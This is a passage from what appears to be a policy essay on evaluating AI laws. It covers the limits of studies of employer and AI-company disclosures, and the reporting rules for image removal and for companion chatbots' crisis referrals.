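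Very few studies go further. *Null Compliance* looked at what employers published, and the scoring of the White House commitments looked at what AI companies disclosed. Both measure behaviour, which is closer to the harm than the text of a law, but neither could show whether fewer applicants suffered discrimination or whether a model became safer. Many of the laws have not applied long enough for anyone to find out, and officials rarely collected baseline figures.

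Laws that began from a named harm should be easier to evaluate. Researchers can measure how long platforms take to remove a reported image and compare that with complaints from before the 48-hour rule. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though a rising number could mean either that chatbots are detecting distress better or that more users are distressed. Nobody has to collect comparable data on people whom hiring software wrongly rejects.
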